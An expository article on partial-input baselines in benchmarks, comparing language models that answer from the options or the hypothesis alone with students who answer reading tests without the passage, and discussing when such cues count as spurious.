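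Evidence from another task gives more reason for caution. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 traces in which models had miscounted items in a list. In 434 of them (62%), the final number could not be derived from the visible reasoning. In one case where the answer was right, a model stopped counting at 93, wrote that it had no precise way to verify the total, and gave the correct figure of 198. It evidently got the number in a way the trace did not show. The 62% doesn't carry over to multiple-choice questions, because counting is a very different task and most of these traces came from failures. But the example shows that a model can give a correct answer without relying on the reasoning in its trace.

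Balepur, Desai and Rudinger accept that they can't prove the traces are faithful and call them "soft evidence", which seems right. The traces show that current models can produce relevant facts, eliminations and plausible questions from the options alone, which is informative even if some traces are after-the-fact justifications. They are less reliable as a measure of how often each strategy determines the answer, because they omit any strategy the model doesn't write down.

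Sorting the traces also adds some uncertainty. A second researcher labelled only 20 of them and agreed with the first 93% of the time. That figure presumably counts individual labels rather than whole traces, since 93% of 20 is not a whole number. When most labels are absent from most traces, two people will often agree by chance. If each label applied to one trace in five, two people who assigned labels at random at that rate would agree 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8²).

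### Checking inferred questions at scale

*BenchMarker* automates the comparison of questions, so it can cover far more items. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answer from the options alone and then guess the original question. In a separate call, a language model judges whether the guess means the same as the original. The toolkit reports a shortcut when the models, by majority vote, choose the right option but don't recover the question.

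Excluding items where the model recovered the question makes the most difference for TruthfulQA. The models answered 83% of its items correctly from the options alone, but only 6% still counted as shortcuts after the toolkit applied this exclusion. By this measure, the models recovered the question in more than nine in ten of their successes. *BenchMarker* concludes that choices-only accuracy overestimates how common shortcuts are. It shares authors with both earlier studies and builds on their method, so it extends their findings to more benchmarks but is not an independent replication.

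The remaining shortcuts are not all real cues either, because the toolkit would count most lucky guesses as shortcuts. It reports a shortcut rate of 12% for MMLU and 31% for HellaSwag. The higher figure fits HellaSwag's known differences in style, but a HellaSwag "question" is the opening of a particular scene, which is very hard to reconstruct from its possible endings. Correct guesses there will therefore rarely come with a matching reconstruction, whatever produced them.

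There are also reasons to doubt the matches. The models choose an option before they guess the question, so they may simply write a question to suit their choice. GPT-5, the automatic judge, was the best of the 23 models tested for the role, but it agreed with human labels on only 82% of 271 items. Two human annotators agreed on 84% of the 50 items they both labelled, so what counts as a match is itself somewhat vague.

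Leakage is the hardest of these problems to rule out, especially for TruthfulQA, where nearly half of the items turned up online. A model trained on an item might recall the gist of the question from its options, which would look the same as inferring it. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger point out that none of the questions in their traces matched the original exactly, but models often remember the content of a text without its wording. In the 2024 study, Phi-2 generated a question about the best way to determine "if two people are related", and the original differed only in using "whether" instead of "if". The options were to compare blood types, handwriting, genes or fingerprints, so the model could have inferred the question or remembered it. If models recovered newly written questions that had never been online about as often, memory could not be the main explanation.

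## People who answer tests with the passage or question removed

Reading tests usually give students a passage followed by multiple-choice questions about it. Education researchers have long removed the passages to see how students do, and the students usually score above chance. *Passage Dependence of Multiple-Choice Items in Reading Comprehension* (Liang, 2019) traces concern about students answering without the passage back to the 1930s. Researchers could also compare these scores with the same students' scores on other tests to study who does well without the passage and why.

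### Scores without the passage

Liang describes two early studies. In 1964, Preston gave 128 college freshmen 30 five-option questions without the passages. They averaged 8.34 correct answers, compared with the 6 expected from guessing. About ten years later, Tuinman tested 9,451 pupils in grades 4 to 6 on five standardised reading tests. Without the passages, average scores ranged from 32% to 50%, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

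College students did even better on the Nelson–Denny Reading Test, which psychologists use to assess adults for reading disorders. Each form has 38 questions with five options, so chance is 20%. Coleman and colleagues reported in 2010 that 253 students scored between 44% and 47% without the passages. Another 26 students, who were at risk of a learning or attention disorder, scored 41%.

These studies removed the passage but kept the question, and a question can reveal a lot about the passage. Schroeder and Tiffin-Richards (2014), in *Kognitive Verarbeitung von Leseverständnisitems mit und ohne Text*, illustrate the format with a question about why Peter isn't going to school today. Someone who hasn't read the story learns from the question that Peter is staying at home, and can guess that he is ill.

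Their experiment also included a human version of the choices-only test. The 366 pupils, from grades 8 and 9 in Berlin, first answered 35 four-option items with the texts, then 35 items from a parallel form without them. In the second set, 191 randomly chosen pupils saw the questions and options, while the other 175 saw only the options.

| What pupils saw | Mean score out of 35 | Per cent | Chance-corrected (%) |
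|---|---|---|---|
| Text, question and options | 16.81 | 48 | 31 |
| Question and options | 11.97 | 34 | 12 |
| Options only | 9.44 | 27 | 3 |

Pupils kept about 40% of their advantage over guessing without the text, but almost none when the question was removed too. Their score from the options alone was still significantly above the chance score of 8.75. Options-only scores were also significantly above chance in an earlier German study by Rost and Sparfeldt. In a third study, by Sparfeldt and colleagues, 764 fourth-graders were given reading items from an international survey and never beat chance from the options alone.

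Tuinman also proposed a way to score individual items, the passage dependence index:

PDI = 1 − (share correct without the passage) / (share correct with it).

A higher value means that the item depends more on its passage, but the index doesn't correct for guessing. Suppose 25% of pupils answer a four-option item correctly without the passage and 50% with it, while the figures for another four-option item are 50% and 100%. Both items have a PDI of 0.5. But without the passage, pupils do no better than chance on the first item, while a third of them may know the answer to the second.

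### Who does well without the passage

Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues made the best-known case against such tests in *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* (1990). The SAT is an American college admission test, and its reading questions then had five options. According to Liang, 61 undergraduates answered the questions with the passages, without them, or without them after 15 minutes of coaching. All three groups scored well above chance, and the coaching made no significant difference. Among students who didn't see the passages, those with higher verbal SAT scores did better.

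Verbal ability predicted success on the Nelson–Denny test too. In a later experiment with 115 undergraduates, those with a verbal comprehension score above 120, where 100 is average, got 18 or 19 of the 38 questions right without the passages. Those who scored 100 or lower got 13 or 14 right.

Liang reports that Keenan and Betjemann found 86% of the questions on the Gray Oral Reading Test could be answered above chance without the passages. Children with a reading disability did as well as other children on these questions, and worse only on questions that needed the passage. This undermines the test more than a high average score alone would, because clinicians use it to find children who read poorly. A child who struggles to read the passage can still answer many of the questions and appear to have no problem.

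### Test-wiseness and partial knowledge

Millman, Bishop and Ebel gave the standard account of test-wiseness in 1965. They defined it as the ability to use the features of a test, or of the situation in which people take it, to get a high score. It is logically independent of knowing the subject. Some of its best-known cues are:

| Cue | How a candidate uses it |
|---|---|
| Length | Choose the longest option, because the writer may have added details to make it strictly correct |
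| Absolute words | Reject options with "always" or "never", which a single exception makes false |
| Similar options | Reject two options that mean the same, because only one option can be right |
| Umbrella term | Prefer an option that covers another: if "asthma" is right, "a lung disease" must be too |
| Convergence | Prefer the option that shares most with the others, such as "20 mg daily" beside "20 mg weekly" and "40 mg daily" |
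| Repeated word | Choose the option that repeats a word from the question |
| Grammatical mismatch | Reject an option that doesn't fit the grammar of the question, such as "orange" after "a" |
| Give-away | Find the answer in another question on the test |

A choices-only model could use the first five cues. The other three require the question or the rest of the test.

Most of these cues appear in *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985), which introduced two 24-item tests of how well students use them. The 39 new medical students who took both tests averaged about 65%, and their scores on the two correlated at 0.68, so some students were consistently better at using the cues than others. Carter (1986), in *Test‐Wiseness for Teachers and Students*, found that seventh-graders were also "quite proficient" at using such cues, while teachers seemed unaware that their questions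 contained them.

A student with partial knowledge can get the same score as a test-wise one. Suppose a question asks which planet has the shortest year, and the options are Mercury, Venus, Jupiter and Neptune. A student who knows only that distant planets take longer to orbit the Sun can reject Jupiter and Neptune, and then has an even chance of being right. A test-wise candidate might also eliminate options, but this student needed some astronomy to do it.

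Test-wiseness should help with subjects a candidate has never studied, whereas partial knowledge should not, so comparing subjects is one way to separate the two. On the Nelson–Denny test, Coleman and colleagues' students answered 47% to 57% of the science questions and 31% to 37% of the humanities questions correctly without the passages. The passages came from school and college textbooks, so students may well have come across the science before. Test-wiseness could explain the gap only if the science questions contained more cues.

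Liang describes a study by Charland and colleagues in which 39 undergraduates could answer open-ended reading questions without the passages. The questions had no answer options to provide cues, although their wording might have helped.

Millikin (1975) tested 306 eleventh-graders and found that test-wiseness was related to both their grades and their general mental ability, though the reported statistics imply that these relationships explain only about 6% and 9% of the variance. Because able students tend to be more test-wise, a correlation between ability and scores earned without the passage doesn't rule out test-wiseness as an explanation for those scores.

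### The dispute over the SAT

Katz and colleagues concluded that the SAT reading task "substantially measures factors unrelated to reading comprehension". They pointed out that students who did well without the passages also tended to have high verbal scores, and that question sets that were hard without a passage tended to be hard in the normal test. Katz, Johnson and Pohl repeated the experiment on the revised SAT in *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* (1999). They again found scores well above chance and called more than 60% of the items flawed. Liang reports that they attributed the scores to outside knowledge, in which they included skill at multiple-choice tests.

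Freedle and Kostin (1994), researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which developed the SAT, defended the test in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* According to the critics' reply, *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, the study used 46 features of the passages and 19 of the questions to predict how many students would get each item right. The passage features sometimes explained more than half of the variation in difficulty, while the question features explained little. Freedle and Kostin inferred that the critics had exaggerated the role of factors other than the passage. *Does the text matter in a multiple choice test of comprehension?* reports a similar result for the short talks in TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, where features of the talks explained at least 33% of the variation.

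This argument has a gap, because passage features can predict difficulty even when nobody reads the passage. A passage about an unfamiliar topic is likely to have questions and options about that topic, which are harder to guess. Freedle and Kostin's regression would then attribute to the passage difficulty that is also present in the questions. Running the same regression on scores from students who never saw the passages would show how much this matters.

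ETS also studied how students answer without the passages. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked verbally able students to describe their strategies. Most often, students chose answers that were consistent with the other questions, or worked out the missing passage's theme from all the questions and options. These strategies were also more successful than others, and the test makers thought they involved verbal reasoning relevant to reading. Powers (1995) also describes the activity as verbal reasoning in the title, *Performance by Gender on an Unconventional Verbal Reasoning Task*.

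Liang's own study of 343 Chinese students taking an English exam fits this account. Questions about the main idea and the meaning of a word in context depended least on the passage, and factual questions depended on it more than inferential ones did. Readers can often tell from a set of questions what a passage is about, but can seldom work out a particular detail in it.

Reading the passage does help. Education Week (1994) reported that Powers and Wilson compared 350 high-school juniors who had no passages with 10,000 students who had taken the test normally. The students with passages did better, by up to 21 percentage points on some items. Since Powers and Wilson describe the juniors as verbally able, the comparison may understate the benefit of reading.

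### What the correlations can decide

Schroeder and Tiffin-Richards set out three explanations for why the same people tend to do well with and without the passage. Katz and colleagues think that both versions of the test measure general verbal ability and knowledge, so neither properly measures reading. Daneman and Hannon, who defended the tests in 2001, think that the normal version measures reading comprehension while the version without passages measures guessing, and that the scores correlate because both draw on vocabulary and background knowledge. Freedle and Kostin think that both versions measure reading, but that the version without passages does so less reliably.

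In the Berlin experiment, scores with and without the text correlated at 0.63. That is close to the highest value one could expect. Measurement error limits the correlation between two tests to about the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which were 0.84 and 0.49 here:

√(0.84 × 0.49) ≈ 0.64.

Apart from measurement error, the two versions ranked pupils almost identically. This is hard to reconcile with Daneman and Hannon's view that the two measure different things, but it can't show whether the shared ability is reading or general verbal intelligence.

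Schroeder and Tiffin-Richards therefore added two tasks meant to isolate reading processes. In one, pupils decided whom a pronoun referred to, as in "Peter helped Frank tidy up because he was ill today". In the other, they combined statements about invented creatures with what they knew about real animals. Performance on these tasks correlated at 0.54 with scores on the reading test when pupils had the text, and at 0.43 when they did not. Controlling for verbal intelligence reduced these correlations to 0.23 and 0.17. Schroeder and Tiffin-Richards concluded that reading tests without texts do measure reading, though not very well.

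That conclusion depends on how specific the two tasks are to reading. To decide that "he" is Frank, a pupil has to judge that an ill person is more likely to need help than to give it. Someone guessing why Peter stayed at home makes the same kind of judgement about what is plausible. Katz and colleagues could call this general reasoning without any change in the correlations.

The options-only scores add little to the dispute. If every pupil guessed at random on 35 four-option items, the standard deviation of their scores would be √(35 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 2.56. The actual standard deviation was 2.80. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so guessing alone would produce about 84% of the variance in these scores, leaving very little that could correlate with other measures.

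### How far the comparison with models goes

People answering without the passage and models answering without the question sometimes succeed in similar ways. Students in Powers and Wilson's study reconstructed the theme of a passage, much as models in Balepur and colleagues' study reconstructed a question. Both groups of researchers relied partly on the explanations the students and models gave of what they did, which may be incomplete.

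Most human studies, however, leave the question in place and show several questions about the same passage, while a choices-only model usually sees only the options of a single item. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, reanalysed the critics' studies, looking at how each item in a set can help test-takers answer the others. The German options-only test is closer to the choices-only setup, but the pupils' 27% still can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 55.7% on ARC. The options for an unfamiliar story don't show what happened in it, whereas a school science question may have only one option that makes scientific sense.

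A trained classifier also learns from thousands of items with the correct answers marked, an advantage no student in these experiments had. If choosing the longest option is right 30% of the time on four-option items, that 5-point excess over chance reaches two standard errors after about 300 marked items. HellaSwag's training set is large enough to reveal far weaker cues. Someone taking a 35-item test without feedback couldn't discover the longest-option cue, although they might already know it as a rule of thumb from years of other tests. Human scores are therefore more comparable with those of prompted models than with those of trained classifiers.

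Even prompted models may be poor substitutes for the people a test is meant for. *Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests* proposes using language models to check reading tests without recruiting students, and tries this on 79 items from the same international survey that Sparfeldt and colleagues used. A model could flag weak items before any child sees them. But it knows far more than a fourth-grader and may have seen the published items in training, so it could answer a question without the passage that few children could. *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items* (2024) offers a protocol that can help detect this problem. It scores an item by how well people or models can answer it with and without the text. Items that models can guess but children can't may still be suitable for testing children, even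 if they are poor items for testing models.

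## When part of an item may properly predict the answer

The critics and defenders of the SAT agreed that students could answer many reading questions without the passages. They disagreed about whether those students were using the ability the test should measure. People who cite partial-input scores against AI benchmarks often pass over that question. Written out in full, their argument runs:

1. Nobody can answer an item with the ability under test unless they see the whole item.
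2. A model that sees only part of each item scores above chance.
3. Therefore the model is using something other than that ability.
4. Therefore the benchmark is flawed.

Step 2 is a measurement, and it is well supported for most of the benchmarks discussed so far. The other steps depend on what the test should measure, which no score can establish.

### Two hypotheses without premises

Step 1 is false for some items. Here are two invented NLI hypotheses:

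- "The boy is older than his biological mother."
- "The man does not own a bicycle."

The first contradicts any premise, because no situation could make it true. A reader who labels it without seeing the premise has used knowledge of what the words mean and has made no mistake. The second could have any of the three labels:

| Premise | Label |
|---|---|
| A man who has never owned a bicycle waits for a bus. | entailment |
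| A man waits for a bus. | neutral |
| A man locks up his own bicycle. | contradiction |

A hypothesis-only model might still answer "contradiction" because of the word "not". On SNLI that guess would often be right, but only because the crowd workers tended to use negation when they wrote contradictions.

Poliak and colleagues distinguished between background knowledge of the world and learned irregularities of a dataset, and each of the two hypotheses is an example of one. Their results include a real case of background knowledge. On the SPR hypotheses about whether someone or something was sentient, their model scored 94% without the premise, compared with a majority baseline of 76%, though it failed when the subject was a phrase such as "Some" or "Each side".

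A stricter definition of the task can rescue step 1. Poliak and colleagues cite Glickman and Dagan, who held that entailment is a relevant notion only for hypotheses that are not facts about the world. In a related definition, a premise entails a hypothesis only if it makes the hypothesis more probable:

P(hypothesis | premise) > P(hypothesis).

The hypothesis "Paris is the capital of France" is almost certain even without the premise, so no premise can make it much more likely, and the item doesn't belong in the task. Including such items is a mistake by the benchmark's makers, but answering them correctly is not a flaw in the model.

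World knowledge can also be a poor basis for an answer. One hypothesis in SciTail, which draws on school science questions, is that humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes. This is true, but the task is to judge whether the premise supports the hypothesis, and the same hypothesis can appear with several premises. If the premise is a sentence about plant cells, the label should be neutral. A model that answers "entailment" because the hypothesis is true is relying on correct biology instead of judging whether the premise supports it.

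### The demand that no word be informative

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues argue in *Competency Problems* (2021) that in a language-understanding task, no single feature of the input, such as one word, should give any information about the label. Each word should therefore occur equally often with every label. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems. This principle would justify step 3.

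Their main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually appears in positive reviews, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader judges the whole sentence. A model that predicts "positive" from the word alone has learned how reviewers tend to use it. Gardner and colleagues accept that this is useful for classifying reviews accurately, and object only if the goal is to test whether a machine understands how people express sentiment. So even on their strict view, step 4 depends on the purpose of the benchmark.

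To find words that break the condition, they use a standard test for proportions. If a word occurs n times, p is the share of those occurrences with a given label and p₀ is the share expected without bias, then

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

For SNLI, p₀ is 1/3. The vocabulary has about 28,000 words, so testing each one at the 1% level would flag about 280 of them by luck. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide the 1% by 28,000, which raises the threshold for z to about 5. The table applies the test to four of Poliak and colleagues' word counts and one invented word:

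| Word | Occurrences | Share with its main label (%) | z | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opposing | 5 | 100 | 3.2 | no |
| no | 31 | 84 | 6.0 | yes |
| Nobody | 52 | 100 | 10.2 | yes |
| sleeping | 108 | 88 | 12.0 | yes |
| invented common word | 10,000 | 36 | 5.7 | yes |

For "sleeping", z is (0.88 − 0.333)/√(0.222/108), or about 12. The test rightly does not flag "opposing", which has the same label every time but appears in only five cases. It does flag the invented word, which a ranking by pointwise mutual information would place near the bottom because barely more than a third of its cases have the same label. In the real data, the words with the highest z for the neutral label are "for" and "to".

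A tiny bias in a common word may be statistically clear without mattering much. To look for an effect, Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI a single word in place of a sentence pair. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The label's predicted probability was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-z words. However, strong cues such as "nobody" also have a high z, so the comparison doesn't show how much the slight biases contribute.

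### Why people break the demand

Gardner and colleagues also explain why human writers will almost never produce data that meets the condition. In their model, a writer draws examples from a perfectly balanced pool. Whenever a negative review containing "amazing" comes up, the writer discards it with probability r and draws again. Out of 100 positive and 100 negative reviews with the word, all the positive ones and 100(1 − r) of the negative ones remain. The share of positive reviews is then

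100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r).

If the writer discards half of the negative examples, 67% of the remaining reviews with "amazing" are positive. If the writer discards only a tenth, 52.6% are. With 1,000 occurrences of the word, z for this smaller bias is about 1.7, which looks like noise. With 10,000, z is 5.3, above the threshold used for SNLI. Collecting more data from the same writers therefore makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't reduce it.

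Gardner and colleagues offer the model only as an approximation of the outcome, not as a literal description of how writers work. It explains why a random quarter of SNLI contains far fewer words above the threshold than the whole dataset, so the number of flagged words is a poor way to compare datasets of different sizes. Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ, because opposite biases cancel out, but habits that come from shared instructions would remain.

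The principle concerns single words, whereas a partial-input model sees a whole sentence or set of options. If one word in the hypotheses is correlated with a label, the hypotheses carry some information about the label. But balancing every word may not remove all such information, because phrases can still be correlated with labels.

### Replies to the principle

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, use four short reviews to show that balancing single words leaves shortcuts behind:

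| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| not bad | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. Yet a model can get every review right by memorising the phrases. It would then wrongly label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". To prevent this, a dataset would have to balance pairs of words too, and then longer combinations for the same reason. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the text no longer predicts the label, so a model cannot learn the task from the dataset.

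NLI items have two parts, and the premise can still determine the answer when the hypothesis is uninformative. Makers of an NLI dataset can therefore sensibly aim for uninformative hypotheses. Feng and colleagues' first dataset had completely uninformative hypotheses and premises that determined the answer, and the same could be true with real premises.

Schwartz and Stanovsky's other objection applies even to this limited aim. They argue that readers need default assumptions because texts leave so much unsaid. For example, people asked to name the president of the United States will normally assume that the question is about the present, although the right answer would differ in a conversation about 2019 or about a television series. Likewise, people are usually happy to receive a gift. If hypotheses about happy recipients were true and false equally often, the dataset would describe a world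 in which gifts please people no more often than they disappoint them, and a model trained on it could not learn the usual reaction.

This argument is stronger for training data than for test data. A language model can learn about gifts from its general training, and a balanced test set leaves that knowledge in place and only stops the model from scoring points with the default alone. Whether it should score those points depends on whether the test is meant to measure common sense or the use of evidence in the premise. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves accept that balancing removes some harmful correlations, and they don't want models to use social stereotypes, such as links between gender and profession, as defaults.

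Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, separates two requirements that discussions of "spurious" features tend to run together. A feature is uninformative if it doesn't help to predict the label. The label is invariant to a feature if changing the feature leaves the label as it was. Neither property implies the other:

| Feature | Does it help to predict the label? | Can changing it change the label? |
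|---|---|---|
| "pizza", where 80% of pizza reviews are positive | yes | no |
| "not" in the four short reviews | no | yes |
| "amazing" in ordinary reviews | yes | yes |

"The pizza was amazing" stays positive if the writer replaces "pizza" with "sushi", even in a town where most sushi reviews are negative. In the four short reviews, "not" occurs equally often with positive and negative labels, but replacing it with "very" reverses the sentiment every time.

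Eisenstein recommends concentrating on features like "pizza", which predict the label even though changing them doesn't change the label. These features are also the most likely to stop predicting it in other data, because tastes in food vary between groups of reviewers far more than the meaning of "amazing" does.

However, this recommendation would leave negation, the best-known artifact in NLI, in place. Adding or removing "not" in a hypothesis can turn an entailment into a contradiction, so negation belongs with "amazing" in the last row. Eisenstein points out that neither requirement can explain why people object to models learning from negation but not from "amazing". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) likewise argues that neither requirement fits features on which the label really depends, and that such features are the more common kind in language tasks.

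Eisenstein concludes that defining a spurious correlation requires knowledge of the task. The negation example supports this. "Amazing" expresses approval in most contexts, so the rule "amazing means positive" roughly describes the word. But the rule "not means contradiction" misdescribes "not", which reverses whatever it applies to, no matter how accurately the rule predicts labels on SNLI.

### Sorting the ways to answer from the options

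The same reasoning applies to choices-only models. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger classify strategies by whether they use skills that multiple-choice questions normally test. But a strategy can be proper on one test and improper on another, as a comparison of a school science exam with a reading test shows:

| Strategy | On a science exam | On a reading test |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting options known to be false | proper, since the exam covers those facts | improper, since the passage should decide |
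| Inferring the question | partly proper: needs science, but also a sense of what examiners ask | disputed, as in the case of the SAT |
| Picking the odd one out | depends on the property that sets it apart | usually improper |
| Using length or wording | improper | improper |

Rejecting false options is the easiest choices-only strategy to defend on a science exam. A model that can identify "spiders eat grass" as false has some of the knowledge the exam covers, though perhaps less than the question requires. The strategy fails if the hidden question asks for the false statement, but the model would then have the right facts and lack only the instruction.

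Question inference is harder to classify, because a skill beyond what the test covers can still distort the score. If two models are equally good at chemistry, the one that is better at predicting what examiners like to ask would score higher on the options alone. This matters little in normal use, because a model that can read the question doesn't need to infer it. But the other strategies in the table can still be used when the question is present.

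A model can have both proper and improper reasons for picking the odd one out. In one trace, the options were a bar graph, a line graph, a scatterplot and a stem-and-leaf plot. The model chose the stem-and-leaf plot because it shows how a single variable is distributed and because it is the least common of the four. The first reason draws on statistics, while the second is a guess about examiners. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger present the trace as evidence of a flaw in the item. In another trace, which they title "Finding Patterns in Choices", the options were −1, +1, −2 and +2. The model chose +1 largely because it expected that answer to be correct more often on tests. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger treat noticing patterns as less problematic than using shallow cues, but this pattern required little mathematics.

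### Recognising an answer and producing one

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger conclude that choices-only accuracy is not enough to show that a model or a dataset is flawed. The best argument for their view is that requiring choices-only models to score at chance would rule out some useful items. The options would have to give no advantage to someone who knows the subject. That is possible if every option is the right answer to some equally likely question, as 23, 45, 46 and 47 could be in questions about chromosomes. But a teacher who wants to know whether pupils believe a common falsehood has good reason to include it as an option, and pupils who can reject it without reading the question have shown that they don't believe it.

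Chandak and colleagues object to multiple choice itself, whatever strategy a model uses. People mostly use language models to produce answers, but in a multiple-choice item the right answer is already given, and the model has to separate it from a few wrong ones. The researchers compare the difficulty of choosing with the difficulty of verification, or judging whether any given answer is correct. A perfect verifier could solve every multiple-choice item by checking the options one at a time, but a perfect chooser might not be able to verify an answer on its own, because it relies on the guarantee that one of the options is right.

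Chandak and colleagues also have evidence that the difference matters. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, both in free form and as multiple choice. They then compared two scoring methods with a rule-based check of the free-form answers, using Scott's π, a measure of agreement on the same scale as Cohen's kappa. Agreement was 0.26 for multiple-choice scoring and 0.97 when a small language model compared each free-form answer with the reference answer. In 85% of the cases where multiple-choice scoring disagreed with the rule-based check, the model had picked the right option but failed to produce the right answer in free form.

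This is strong evidence that picking an answer is not a good substitute for producing one, but it is not evidence that choices-only cues caused the gap. Multiple choice is also easier for a model that uses the question, because it can substitute each option into an equation, or calculate an approximate result and take the nearest option.

The alternative also has limits, because many exam questions depend on their options to show what kind of answer is wanted. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions for reasons such as this. They also say that multiple choice reliably measures how well a model does on multiple-choice tests. Both groups can therefore be right, since rejecting a false option is good evidence that a model knows a fact but poor evidence that it could have stated the right answer unprompted.

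### Two questions to ask about a cue

Schwartz and Stanovsky list several meanings of "spurious" in the research literature, including a correlation that doesn't hold in new contexts and one that exists for no good reason. For benchmarks, these meanings suggest asking whether the correlation between part of an item and its answer holds in other contexts, and whether there is a good reason for it.

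One test is whether the cue would still predict the answer if another person wrote new items on the same subject under different instructions. Negation in NLI probably fails this test. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words go with contradictions in crowdsourced data but not in text that people wrote under more natural conditions. The instructions need to change as well as the writer. Cues from SNLI also worked on hypotheses written by GPT-4, but GPT-4 had received almost the same instructions as the crowd workers.

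*Is using the cue part of what the test claims to measure?* The answer depends on what the test's makers say it is for. Rejecting a false claim about spiders is part of "science knowledge" but not of "understanding the passage." If the makers never state a purpose, nobody can settle whether a choices-only score counts against their benchmark.

Often the two answers agree. One of Balepur, Desai and Rudinger's items asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, a model correctly chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle. The kitchen cue no longer led to the right answer, and it has nothing to do with chemistry. A model that saw the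 question and knew that burning fuel releases heat would have answered both versions correctly.

But the answers can also differ, as in this invented item about the boiling point of pure water:

> (A) 80 °C (B) 90 °C (C) 100 °C at sea-level pressure (D) 110 °C

A model that always picks the longest option answers this question correctly. The cue probably passes the first test, because a new writer would likely reproduce it. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, so any careful writer has a reason to qualify the correct answer but no need to qualify the wrong ones. The cue fails the second test, because choosing the longest option takes no knowledge of physics.

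The second test should take priority in judging legitimacy. A model that relied on length could do well on many exams while knowing very little, and new questions from another careful writer would not expose it. The chromosome item is the reverse case. Rejecting 45 and 47 can take real knowledge of biology, but a new writer might offer 12 and 80 instead, and that particular knowledge would no longer help. The first test is still valuable because researchers can run it, by training a partial-input model on one writer's items and scoring it on another's. It shows which cues are habits of a particular writer or set of instructions, but someone still has to judge the remaining cues.

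## Whether models given the whole item rely on the shortcut

A clearly spurious cue, such as negation in SNLI, distorts a benchmark's scores only if full-input models use it. A partial-input baseline can't show whether they do, so researchers test the full-input model. They either compare its accuracy on different groups of items, or change an item and see whether the model's answer changes.

### Easy and hard items

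Gururangan and colleagues split each NLI test set by the results of their hypothesis-only classifier. The items it labelled correctly were "easy" and the rest were "hard". They then tested three of the best NLI models of the time, all trained on whole pairs (accuracy in per cent):

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
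| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

The MultiNLI figures are for the test set with the same genres as the training data. The gaps of 21 to 30 points between easy and hard items are the evidence for the claim that NLI models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis.

The scores rule out complete reliance on the shortcut. A model that always gave the classifier's answer would get every hard item wrong, but DIIN got nearly three quarters of the hard SNLI items right.

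Partial reliance would fit the figures. Suppose DIIN follows the classifier's cues on a share r of all items, and answers the rest from both sentences with accuracy q. Its expected scores are

r + (1 − r)q on easy items and (1 − r)q on hard items.

The gap between them is r, so DIIN would be following cues on about 21% of the items, and q would be about 92%.

But a model that never used a cue could produce the same scores. Suppose DIIN gets 97% of straightforward items right and 60% of difficult ones. If 90% of the easy subset and 34% of the hard subset were straightforward, it would score about 93% and 73%. Some imbalance is likely, because an item can be easy for several reasons. When a worker turns "dog" into "animal", the word "animal" is a cue to the label, but the inference is also simple for anyone who reads the premise. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the easy items contain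 real inferences like this. Mislabelled items probably also collect in the hard subset, since neither the hypothesis-only model nor DIIN is likely to predict their incorrect labels.

A recent version of this split supports the second explanation. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues found that models given the whole item did much better on questions that strong models could answer from the options alone. But when they counted only the options-only successes in which the strong models had not inferred the question, full-input accuracy on those items was slightly lower than on the rest. If shortcuts caused the gap, these items should have been among the easiest. The gap may instead arise because items whose question can be inferred are easier.

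Researchers can improve the split by specifying the cue in advance. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested models on items where word frequency favours the wrong label, and models fine-tuned on NLI data did poorly. This is better evidence that models rely on a particular cue, but the misleading items may still be harder for other reasons.

### Editing the premise

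Srikanth and Rudinger changed the context of each item they selected so that its correct label changed too, which avoided comparing different items. They selected items that either a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, since these were the most likely to contain cues. One author edited the items, and another labelled the results without seeing the intended answers.

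Half of the 600 items came from SNLI. The rest came from a dataset of *defeasible* inference, where the hypothesis is uncertain and an extra sentence, the update, makes it more or less likely. In one item, an audience listens to a concert in the dark, and the hypothesis is that the concert is at night. The update is that blackout curtains cover the windows, which makes the hypothesis less likely. When the researchers changed the hypothesis to say that the concert was during the day, the same update made it more likely. The partial-input model for this task receives only the update, so it would give the same answer both times.

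They tested a RoBERTa model that had trained on the whole items:

| Original label | New label | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | neutral | 76 |
| entailment | contradiction | 76 |
| neutral | entailment | 42 |
| neutral | contradiction | 78 |
| contradiction | entailment | 90 |
| contradiction | neutral | 78 |
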